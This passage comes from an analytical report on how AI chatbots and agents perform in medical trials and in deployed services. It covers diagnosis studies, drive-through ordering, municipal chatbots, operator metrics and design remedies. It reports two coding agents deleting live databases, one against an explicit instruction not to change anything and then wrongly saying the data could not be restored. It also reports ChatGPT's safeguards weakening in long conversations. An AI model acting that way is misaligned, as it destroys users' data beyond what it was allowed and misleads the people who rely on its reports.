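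The participants' reports are also uncertain, because some people misremember a diagnosis and some doctors make the wrong one. A person who has had a chronic illness for years may describe exactly the symptoms that identify it. Participants also saw the chatbot's list before they finished, so some may have repeated its suggestions to their doctor.

The doctors on the panel provide the human comparison that the UK trial lacked, at least for one step. For each conversation, two of them read the transcript without the chatbot's suggestions and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third judged all three lists without knowing who had written them. The odds of including the reported diagnosis were 2.56 times as high for the chatbot's list as for the doctors' lists, and the difference was greatest when the doctors were unsure of their own lists.

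Given the same messages from the public, the model did better than experienced doctors, which is evidence against brittleness in the step from messages to diagnosis. The comparison is weak evidence about the interview, because the doctors could not ask their own questions, which might have drawn out different information.

### A second population

People who wear a Fitbit may not be typical patients, so Breda and colleagues also tested the model on 1,509 people from a general survey panel. This group had a quite different mix of illnesses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for both groups, the model's top-five accuracy was 72.6% in one and 77.7% in the other.

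The paper's main text gives 72.6% for the panel and 77.7% for the Fitbit users, but its tables give the reverse. The tables are probably right, because their accuracy figures for each type of illness add up to 77.7% for the panel and 72.6% for the Fitbit users.

On that reading, accuracy was 5 points higher in the new population, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The mix of illnesses does not explain the difference. Applying the Fitbit users' accuracy for each of the 12 broad types of illness to the panel's mix gives 72.4%, almost the same as their unadjusted accuracy.

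A more likely reason is how the researchers collected the information. Panel members filled in a long survey about a past illness instead of talking to the chatbot, and the researchers rewrote the questions and answers as a conversation. Every panel member therefore answered the full set of questions, whereas the Fitbit figure includes ordinary chats in which the chatbot might ask nothing. Panel members also already knew their diagnosis, which may have shaped what they remembered.

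The check is reasonable evidence that the model can diagnose people from a different population when given a complete set of answers, but it does not test whether the chatbot can get those answers from people less used to technology.

Both accuracy figures may be somewhat high, because when Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automatic judge, disagreed with the doctors, it had usually accepted a match that they rejected. Breda and colleagues checked it against doctors' judgments only for the Fitbit conversations, so it could be more or less lenient with the survey answers.

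### A person's answer and a model's list

The two trials scored different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Breda and colleagues found an accuracy above 70% when they scored the list the model produced, regardless of how the person interpreted it. In the UK trial, Bean and colleagues scored the conclusion the person reached, and fewer than 34.5% of chatbot users named a relevant condition.

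The UK trial's closest equivalent to SymptomAI's accuracy is the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66 to 73%. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because SymptomAI had five attempts to match one diagnosis, while the UK models made about two suggestions and could match any condition on the doctors' list.

Breda and colleagues attribute the poor result in the UK mainly to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. The UK data only partly support this, because the larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. If a perfect interview had raised the share of conversations with a relevant suggestion to 94.9%, and participants had still used about half of those suggestions in their answers, about 48% would have named a relevant condition. That is roughly the same as the control group managed without a chatbot.

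SymptomAI's users might have done better than that, because a list of possible diagnoses at the end of an interview may be clearer than suggestions scattered through a chat. But they might have found five possibilities harder to choose between than two. Asking users what they thought was wrong and what they planned to do would have shown whether the list helped them.

### Preparing for an appointment

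A chatbot can also help a patient prepare for an appointment and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026. The analysis covered 866 conversations with 802 US adults.

All the chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. The control version answered health questions and kept a summary for the visit. The preparation agent came in a standard and a concise version. Both asked about the patient's situation, explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, gave general health information, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary, in that order.

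| | Control | Preparation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Doctors rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Doctors rated every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The improvement in feeling prepared was 16.8 points, with a margin of error of about 12 because only 79 control conversations had a survey response. Tan and colleagues conclude that the structure made conversations more useful without making them less safe. The safety ratings are consistent with that conclusion, but the doctors reviewed only 272 conversations, so a fall of several points is also possible.

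Selection after random assignment is also a problem here. Of 5,960 people assigned to a chatbot, 1,656 started using it. Tan and colleagues then excluded conversations that were empty, unrelated to health, started from the wrong part of the app or held by people who turned out to be ineligible. This left 37% of the control group's conversations and 46% of the preparation group's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Specialist appointments made up 35.2% of the preparation group's remaining conversations and 22.7% of the control group's. The benefits for feeling prepared and knowing what to ask remained after adjustment for visit type and other characteristics, but adjustment can't account for every factor that made people stay or leave.

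Feeling prepared may not lead to a better appointment. Two weeks later, 59 people reported having seen a clinician, and 71.7% of those in the preparation group had raised the topics they prepared, compared with 69.2% in the control group. Only 13 of the 59 were in the control group, so one person more or less would have changed its figure by almost 8 percentage points.

Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings of the same conversations. τ-bench participants' opinions of an agent were similarly unrelated to its grades. A company that measures only satisfaction could therefore miss a decline in the quality of its health advice.

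### Newer models and real patients

All three trials used models that developers have since replaced. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the UK trial by saying that current models answer health questions significantly better than the one tested, and cited internal data showing fewer hallucinations and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. Fewer errors would give users fewer wrong suggestions to choose between, but the data do not show whether people now describe their symptoms more fully or reach better conclusions.

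Breda and colleagues used later Gemini models to produce new lists of diagnoses from the conversations they had already collected. Accuracy rose only slightly, which suggests that missing information, the reported diagnoses or the limits of diagnosis by text matter more than the model's medical knowledge. A newer model might also have asked better questions, but researchers can't test that with finished transcripts.

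Hua and colleagues studied the questions newer models ask by sending scripted messages in July 2026 to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the model that OpenAI's alias for its latest chat model pointed to at the time. In one of the four cases, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, a potentially life-threatening combination.

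In 9 of 12 conversations, the models, given no special instructions, offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three questions about urgency, so the models asked more questions than the ordinary chatbot in Google's 2025 study, although the messages were different. In the vomiting case, however, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

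A short instruction to ask before advising eliminated the early self-care advice, but even with it, only one of the three models asked about illness or medication at that point. Each case ran once per model and condition. The patients were scripted and always went on to reveal the danger, whereas a real patient might stop reading after the advice about toast and bananas.

Other tests of recent models also had no human participants, so they can't show how the models' advice would affect what people do. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026)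 argues that the form of a test also affects how often models seem to make such mistakes.

In a study published in *The Lancet*, 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the preset safety rules, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a paper questionnaire would have prepared the doctors just as well.

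## Failures reported from deployed systems

Evidence about deployed agents comes mostly from complaints, court rulings, audits and companies' own statements. These sources describe actual harm to customers, but they seldom include a test of the same agent under its original conditions, so it is often hard to tell whether a change in conditions caused the failure.

Six failures from 2022 to 2026 are fairly well documented. The clearest example of distribution shift is ChatGPT's failures in long conversations, which OpenAI reported. Distribution shift may also have contributed to the failures of New York City's business chatbot and Taco Bell's voice ordering, though other causes explain much of what went wrong. Air Canada's chatbot simply gave a wrong answer to an ordinary question, and two coding agents deleted live databases because basic safeguards were missing.

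### Long conversations with ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI says this can happen because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

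OpenAI's statement is credible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But it gives no failure rates, and conversation length may not be the only cause of the failures. People who talk to a chatbot for hours during a crisis may also write less directly than people in short exchanges, which would make their messages harder to interpret at any point. OpenAI also reports that its classifiers, the programs that check for harmful content, sometimes underestimated how serious the content was, which could happen just as easily at the start of a conversation.

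OpenAI has since described new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health, which suggests that its earlier tests covered such conversations less well. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) reported that safe responses in long simulated conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also gives no matching scores for short conversations, which would show whether the gap between short and long conversations had closed.

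### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Journalists tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it gave answers that would have led employers to take a cut of workers' tips, suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and told users that a business could refuse cash.

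These errors were on the chatbot's main subject, so unfamiliar topics can't explain them. A recent rule change can't explain the answer about cash either, because the city's law against refusing cash dates from 2020.

The evidence of distribution shift comes from a later audit, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors asked the chatbot about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful answer. When they changed the ending to "5 year old kid", they got a detailed one. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the answers, though a human clerk would have understood every version. The auditors warned that the chatbot might therefore work less well for people with learning disabilities or people who speak English as a second language.

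The auditors also asked a question about business rubbish disposal twice in identical words. The chatbot refused the first time and answered in detail the second. Such random variation could also explain the summer-camp result, and the auditors would have had to ask each version of that question many times to rule it out. The city also kept updating the data behind the chatbot, which may have changed some answers.

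New York City also extended its chatbot from business rules to general city services in March 2025. That summer, the chatbot refused questions about rubbish collection, cash assistance and business licences, replying that it knew only about New York City government topics. It had covered business licences from the beginning, so the added topics are at best a partial explanation for the refusals.

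Nobody outside the city government can compare the chatbot's test results with its performance in use. When the auditors asked about testing, the city gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary did not show whether the testers had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The city took the chatbot down by February 2026, after Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable".

### Voice ordering at drive-throughs

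Fortune (2024) reported that by July 2024 Taco Bell's parent company, Yum! Brands, had spent more than two years tuning and testing its voice-ordering system and was "confident in its effectiveness". A year later, the system was in more than 500 restaurants and Taco Bell was reconsidering where to use it. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes two videos with millions of views. In one, a customer apparently crashed the system by ordering 18,000 cups of water. In the other, a man ordered a large Mountain Dew and the system kept asking what he wanted to drink with it.

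Neither video is good evidence of distribution shift. The water order was a prank, and a limit on quantities would have stopped it. The repeated question could be an ordinary software fault that would also occur in a quiet test.

Statements from the companies involved make a shift more plausible. Taco Bell's digital chief, Dane Mathews, said that people are sometimes better placed to take orders, especially when a restaurant is busy. The head of Omilia, which supplies the system, described drive-throughs as noisy and fast, with menus that change by store and by day, according to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. Omilia has a reason to emphasise these conditions because it sells a product designed for them, but noise, accents and interruptions also lowered the scores of most voice agents in Sierra's controlled tests. Taco Bell has not published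 a comparison of error rates in its early test restaurants and later ones, which would settle the question.

Mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, provide better evidence than videos because they record successes as well as failures. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) includes 120 visits to restaurants with voice AI at three chains.

| Who took the order | Share of AI visits | Orders correct |
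|---|---|---|
| AI from beginning to end | 72% | 81% |
| AI, then an employee | 21% | 95% |
| Average of the main study, 13 chains | – | 87% |

In the remaining 7% of AI visits, the system only greeted the customer. Special requests, such as a change of ingredient, accounted for 62% of the wrong AI orders. In the main study, orders at ordinary drive-throughs were often wrong too. The AI took about 86 orders alone, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap between 81% and 87% could be due to chance. Intouch also checked the food the customer received, so some of the errors probably happened in the kitchen.

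Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* reports that accuracy at AI locations rose from 82.5% to 90.8%. The newer figure matches 109 correct orders out of 120, but the AI took part in only 92 of those visits, so the figure seems to include 28 orders that employees took by themselves. The chains may also have changed. Intouch visited Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's in 2026, whereas The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* lists Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's for the 2025 voice-AI visits. Voice ordering may well have improved, but the 8-point rise doesn't establish by how much.

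Restaurants kept using automated ordering after the embarrassing videos. By July 2026, Taco Bell had it in more than 890 restaurants. McDonald's, which had ended its own test in 2024, planned to explore it again, according to Restaurant Dive.

### Air Canada's refund advice

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite rule, that the reduction did not apply to completed trips.

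Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada contains no sign of distribution shift. An airline should expect grieving customers to ask about bereavement fares, and nothing in the ruling suggests that Moffatt worded the question unusually. There is also no evidence of concept shift, which would have occurred if Air Canada had changed its policy without updating the chatbot. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The case is important for the law on liability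 for chatbots' mistakes, but it provides very little evidence about brittleness.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it not to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and promised an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit then began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

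A similar failure occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* lists the problems he identified. The hosting company, Railway, let a single command delete a storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data. The agent's access token also had broad permissions, so a mistake in a test environment could affect the live one.

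Moving from a test database to a live one changes the conditions, but these agents may have behaved the same way in both. Deleting a test database delays a developer by a few minutes and nobody reports it, while deleting a live one can stop a business. Showing brittleness would require giving the same agent the same jobs in both environments and finding that it made more mistakes in the live one. The Replit agent did fail by ignoring an instruction, but the harm in both cases depended on missing safeguards, and a human contractor with the same access could have caused it too.

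### What operators can measure

Unlike outsiders, a company that runs an agent has a record of every conversation. It can count how often customers leave partway through, contact the company again about the same problem, or need a person to take over. It can also track changes in what customers ask for.

All of these measures are easy to misread, because a customer who gives up can look the same in the record as one who is satisfied. Both stop typing. Suppose an agent has 1,000 conversations in a month, with these results:

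| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 600 |
| The agent passed the customer to a person | 150 |
| The customer gave up and phoned later | 100 |
| The customer gave up for good | 150 |

Many companies track containment, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person. Suppose an agent talks to 1,000 customers, solves the problems of 600 and transfers 150 to a person. Of the other 250, 100 phone the company later and 150 give up. Containment is 85%, although the agent solved only 60% of the problems. If the company links phone calls to earlier chats, it can find the 100 customers who phoned and lower its estimate of the share solved to 75%. That estimate still includes the 150 who gave up, because they leave no further record.

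Bad design can also raise containment. If the company hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 150 customers who would have used it give up, containment rises to 95%. The agent still solves 60% of the problems, and 100 more customers go without help.

New York City and its auditors disagreed about how to count chatbot answers that users hadn't rated. Users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative. The city responded that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses, which, as the auditors pointed out, treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure could overstate dissatisfaction, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. The share of bad answers could be anywhere from about 2%, if all the unrated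 answers were good, to 99%, if they were all bad.

The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. The city claimed more than 95%, but it divided by the number of questions with a recorded answer. Dividing by all the questions users asked gives 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. A success rate is hard to trust without knowing how many conversations are missing from the records used to calculate it.

Transfers to a person are easier to count, but a transfer is not always a failure. In Intouch's 2025 visits, orders that an employee took over were more accurate than those the AI handled alone. A low transfer rate could mean the agent rarely needs help or that staff rarely notice when it does. The Next Web reports that employees stepped in on 3% of AI visits at Bojangles and 33% at Wendy's. With about 40 visits to each chain, that gap is too large to be chance, but it could reflect the menus or staff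 habits as well as the quality of the AI.

A count of human interventions also has to include everyone who intervenes. Presto Automation, which sold voice ordering to restaurants, told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) finds that this figure left out workers outside the restaurants, mostly in the Philippines and India. Those workers entered every order taken by the first version of Presto's own system, and about 70% of orders taken by the next version in the second half of 2023. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

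Tracking what customers ask about helps a company distinguish changes in their needs from changes in its agent. As with a changing mix of user groups, the overall transfer rate can rise just because a harder topic has become more common, so the company should compare rates within each topic. Measuring how much requests have changed is not enough alone, since Seegmiller and Preum found that larger shifts in logged prompts did not always do more harm.

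### Customers who adapt or leave

An agent's error rate can fall because customers have adapted to it. In *Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus* (2025), de Jong, Min and Lai of Google studied an ordering agent that Google was testing at two restaurant chains. They visited three restaurants and interviewed 47 customers and 18 employees. Regular customers had learned to order one item at a time and to pause between items. The agent would make fewer errors as more customers learned this, but it would still struggle with someone who ordered normally. Errors could rise again if the agent were introduced in a new town, where customers had not learned to order this way.

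De Jong and colleagues suggest that some customers might also avoid asking for changes to a dish because they doubt that the agent can handle them. If a customer dislikes onions but doesn't say so for this reason, the order still matches the record and counts as correct.

Other customers stop using the agent. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner, in which only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If people do what they say, an agent that fails speakers of one dialect will gradually lose them, and its average success rate will rise because the remaining customers are easier to serve. A company could detect this by checking whether customers whose first conversation went badly return to the agent less often than others.

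The survey measures attitudes, so it can't establish how often chatbots fail or how many customers leave. What people say about chatbots also may not match what they do. Of those surveyed, 49% were open to using a company's chatbot if there was one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service. Part of that gap may be because many companies did not offer one.

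### What incident reports can establish

A well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen and sometimes shows how. It can also be enough to justify a repair. PocketOS could conclude that deleting a database should require confirmation without knowing how often agents delete them.

Incident reports can't establish how often an agent fails, because companies rarely publish the total number of conversations and nobody collects all the failures. Taco Bell is a partial exception, since it said by August 2025 that its voice system had successfully processed two million orders. At the 19% error rate Intouch found across three chains for orders that AI took alone, about 380,000 of those orders would have been wrong. Some of those errors would be the kitchen's fault, and Taco Bell's own rate may differ. Even so, the few videos that drew attention show a tiny and unusual fraction of the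 errors.

Failures are more likely to become news if they are funny, expensive or illegal, or happen to someone with an audience. Lemkin and Crane both described theirs on X, where other developers and journalists saw them. A customer who receives the wrong side dish, or whose dialect leads an agent to exchange the wrong item, has little reason to contact a reporter. Public reports therefore probably underrepresent ordinary brittleness of the kind Seshadri and colleagues measured when agents served AAVE speakers.

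Incident databases that draw on news stories share this selection. The AI Incident Database's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* (2025) is a BBC story, filed under an incident named after the prank. Database summaries can also add errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry written partly by AI, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data.

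Reports of failures can increase without agents becoming less reliable. Taco Bell's system went from about 500 restaurants to 890 in a year, so complaints could have risen by about three-quarters with no change in the rate of errors. Journalists may also start paying more attention to AI failures, or lose interest once the stories become familiar.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit and New York cases as agents that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use. The failures are real, but showing that performance dropped would require the assessment results and a comparable measurement from use. An operator could get that measurement by taking a random sample of conversations, checking what the agent did, and later asking the customers whether it had solved their problem. About 400 conversations would be enough to estimate the success rate to within 5 percentage points, if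 most of the customers replied. Repeating this after a new group of customers arrived, or after the menu or software changed, would show whether the success rate had fallen.

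## Whether design changes that help in one setting help in another

A developer whose agent fails with real customers can change the model's input, train the model further or reorganise the scaffold around it. Such changes often raise the agent's score on the test that revealed the problem. To count as remedies for brittleness, they should also help with customers, tasks or tools the developer did not consider.

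### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether a design change helps elsewhere compares the same model with and without the change, both in the setting the change was designed for and in one the developer didn't draw on when designing it. The four scores show what share of the original improvement remains in the new setting, which is called the retained gain. Testing on new examples from the original setting is a weaker test. If a developer wrote a prompt after reading failed refund conversations, testing it on more refund conversations can't show whether it helps with flight bookings.

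The original gain can also be due to chance. Suppose a team tries ten prompts, none of which affects the agent's true success rate of 60%, and tests each on its own set of 100 tasks. The best of the ten will score about 67.5% on average, by chance alone. That gain will disappear on new tasks, even of the same kind, so a low retained gain does not prove that the new setting caused the loss. To check, the team also needs to test the chosen prompt on fresh tasks from the original setting.

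Many design changes give the model more text to read, which could affect its answers whatever the text contains. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of written plans for retail agents, controls for this by comparing a real plan with a sham one.

### Repeating or condensing the conversation

The simplest remedies for requests that arrive in pieces change only the text the model receives. Laban and colleagues tried having each user message repeat everything the user had said so far. GPT-4o's average score rose from 59.1% to 65.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4% to 61.8%, which closed 18% and 31% of the gap to their scores with complete instructions. Restating the request only once, at the end, worked better for both models, but in a live conversation the last message can't be identified in advance. Repetition also makes conversations longer. If a user sends eight messages of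 equal length, the model receives 36 messages' worth of user text instead of eight.

Laban and colleagues saw a smaller effect from a hint in the system prompt, which told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. The average score rose by only about 1 point. The score for writing Python rose by 6.7 points, but the score for tool calls fell by 6.0, so a developer who had tested the hint only on Python would have expected tool calls to improve too.

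An instruction can also help one model and harm another. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) told five small open models not to answer until the user had stated every value needed. On maths problems given in pieces, Phi-4's score rose from 61.2% to 67.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 44.7% to 31.3%. When Llama 3.1 8B had to judge in a separate step whether it had enough information to answer, its score fell to 4.4%.

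Condensing the history is the opposite of repeating it. In the method of Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, a second model shortens the conversation every four turns, while the user is still typing. It works from handwritten examples that show what to keep word for word and what to drop. A simple program blocks the shortening when a conversation is long and its replies overlap heavily. These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B:

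| Kind of conversation | Full history | Condensed history | Average length of history, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 81.1% | 86.8% | 165 → 124 |
| Maths | 83.5% | 84.8% | 1,260 → 354 |
| Python | 74.7% | 77.3% | 539 → 272 |
| Database queries | 77.0% | 79.4% | 105 → 104 |
| Recalling earlier information | 94.2% | 92.2% | 1,258 → 562 |
| Expanding on a topic (out of 10) | 8.6 | 7.9 | 873 → 648 |

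The method hardly shortened the database conversations, yet their score rose by 2.5 points, so a gain of that size can evidently arise by chance. The gains in maths and Python are about as small, so they may also be due to chance. Singh and colleagues found no significant difference in performance across the ten collections of conversations they tested. However, they report a higher average for all 13 models they tried, including a 3.3% improvement for GPT-5, which suggests a small real benefit on some tasks.

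The clearer benefit is lower token use, since the history shrank by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations. Singh and colleagues estimate that shortening a 4,000-token history by the average amount would bring the reply about a second sooner. Condensing also uses tokens in the background, so it saves few overall in short conversations.

This study comes closer to a fair test than most, because seven of the ten collections were not used to develop the method. When Singh and colleagues added distracting messages, condensing the conversations raised scores by up to 7 points, compared with about 4 on similar conversations with filler or repeated messages. However, the distractions were partly familiar, because the handwritten examples had included irrelevant turns to leave out.

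Condensing can also delete important information. Without the program that prevents this, scores fell from 0.18 to 0.09 for table captions and from 0.13 to 0.08 for document summaries. Condensing a service conversation full of order numbers and payment details might carry the same risk. None of the test conversations had an agent using tools over several turns, so the results don't measure that risk.

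Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026), in *SeDT*, keep every user message and label it "confirmed" or "uncertain". A program chooses the label by scoring the message's relevance to the goal, based on its meaning, wording and position. Average scores rose in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of task. Part of the gain may come from showing the model all the user's messages again at the end, which had already helped in the experiment by Laban and colleagues.

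The labels need a goal sentence for each kind of task, such as "Calculate and give the final numerical answer". A customer's unexpected request would not have one. The labels can also be odd. In one published example, the program marked the question itself in a maths problem about dance classes as uncertain.

### Rewriting scattered requests

Liu and colleagues' rewriting step, in which a second model turns the conversation into one clear request, produced the largest gains without training. The gains varied by task, with GPT-5.2 improving by 40.6 points on tool calls, 29.7 on Python, 15.1 on database queries and 11.0 on maths. Its average with rewriting was still 18.5 points below its score with complete instructions.

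The rewriting model follows a short list of rules that another model wrote. For five problems from each of the four kinds of task, Liu and colleagues paired a failed conversation with the complete request that had succeeded, and the other model compared the pairs to work out what a good rewrite does. Liu and colleagues left those problems out of the test, so the results show that the rules work on new problems of the same four kinds, but not whether they work on other kinds of task.

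There is reason to expect that rewriting rules designed for one kind of task will work less well on others. One published rule is to begin with the initial conditions and end with the question, which suits a maths problem better than a complaint. Another is to take facts only from the user and ignore the AI's replies. If an agent offers a flight at 14:00 and the customer writes "yes, that one", a rewrite that followed this rule strictly would leave out the flight. An easy first check would be to write the rules from three of the four kinds of task and test them on the fourth.

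A plain summary worked less well than a rewritten request. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average by only 1.1 points and lowered its database score from 52.5% to 44.9%. The rewriting step, however, adds a model call before each answer. Giving the rewriting model the example conversations themselves worked about as well as giving it the rules, but used 3.6 times as many tokens.

### Found in Conversation

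Training can change the model's behavior directly, without adding a step to the scaffold. Chen and colleagues reason that a model can serve as its own teacher because it usually solves a problem when all the pieces arrive in one message.

In the first of two training stages, the model learns from conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail until the user has supplied everything. Nearly all the final answers in these conversations are correct answers the model itself gave when it received the same pieces in a single message. After this stage, the model tends to wait too long before answering.

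The second stage uses two copies of the model. The teacher receives all the pieces in one message and writes an answer. The student receives the pieces over several turns and writes its own replies along the way. Both copies then go through the teacher's answer and, at each position $t$, give a probability to every possible next token. If $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $q_t$ the student's, the training reduces the average difference between them over the answer $Y$:

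$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\left[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|m_t)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\|m_t)\right], \qquad m_t=\tfrac12(p_t+q_t)$$

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every position. The loss gives the student a signal for every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole conversation. Training changes only a small set of weights added to the original model.

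Chen and colleagues trained five models on maths problems and tested them on 103 others, with ten simulated conversations for each:

| Model | Pieces in one message, before | Pieces over several turns, before | Pieces over several turns, after | Share of gap closed | Pieces in one message, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% | 72.3% |
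| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% | 82.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% | 77.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% | 88.0% |

These gains are too large to be due to chance. The main side effect was that the smallest model lost 7.6 points on problems it received in one message (last column). The others lost at most 4.4 points, which could be noise. Four of the five models also used 17 to 33% fewer tokens per conversation, because they stopped writing long answers based on guesses.

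Both stages contributed, with Llama 3.1 8B reaching 55.6% after the first and 71.7% after the second. It reached only 60.0% when the student's earlier replies came from a fixed collection instead of its own output, which suggests that a model needs to train on conversations it produces itself. Chen and colleagues report only one pairing in which a model learned from a different model. Llama 3.2 3B, with Llama 3.1 8B as its teacher, fell from 39.2% to 30.7%.

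### Found in Conversation beyond maths

Chen and colleagues also report average gains across the five models of 31.6 points in database queries and 43.5 in tool calls, compared with 22.4 in maths. Dividing the first two figures by the maths gain would give retained gains of 1.4 and 1.9, as if the training worked better on tasks it had not covered.

These gains did not carry over from maths unaided, because each model first had extra training on the new kind of task, with 96 to 201 database examples or 45 to 67 tool-call examples. This training covered only the final answer, so the habit of waiting did come from maths, but the training also taught the models the required format. Phi-4 rose from 29.9% to 89.0% on tool calls, although it had scored only 67.3% when the pieces arrived in one message. Closing the whole multi-turn gap would have raised it only to that level, so at least 21.7 of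 the 59.1 points it gained came from something else. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a strict checker that had rejected many of the original model's answers for their format.

Two further tests would separate the effect of the maths training from that of the extra examples. One would give the maths-trained model database problems without the extra examples, and the other would give the original model the same problems with them.

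Chen and colleagues tested the trained Llama 3.1 8B with a simulated user who stated wrong values and corrected them later, behaviour that the training conversations had not included. The model succeeded in 69.5% of these conversations, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems with an ordinary simulated user. The result of this small test is encouraging, but there is no matching score for the untrained model, so how much of the gain from training carried over is unknown.

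### Fixed workflows and free planning

Scaffolds differ in who decides the next step. In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the sequence. A program for returns might always identify the customer, look up the order, check the policy and ask for confirmation before issuing the refund. With free planning, the model chooses each step. A fixed sequence prevents some mistakes, such as refunding before checking the policy, but it can make it harder to help a customer who needs something the developer did not expect.

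*Beyond IVR* (2026) compares customer service agents that a structured workflow guides through company procedures with agents that have only a fixed prompt. Across 703 conversations in three domains, the agents with the workflow followed policy better, and some smaller models with it did better than larger ones without it. This is good evidence that workflows can help in several domains, provided that somebody has modelled each domain's procedures precisely. The paper acknowledges that this is hard where rules change often or the documentation is poor. It also scores the agents using graphs of the procedures, which may favour an agent built around such graphs.

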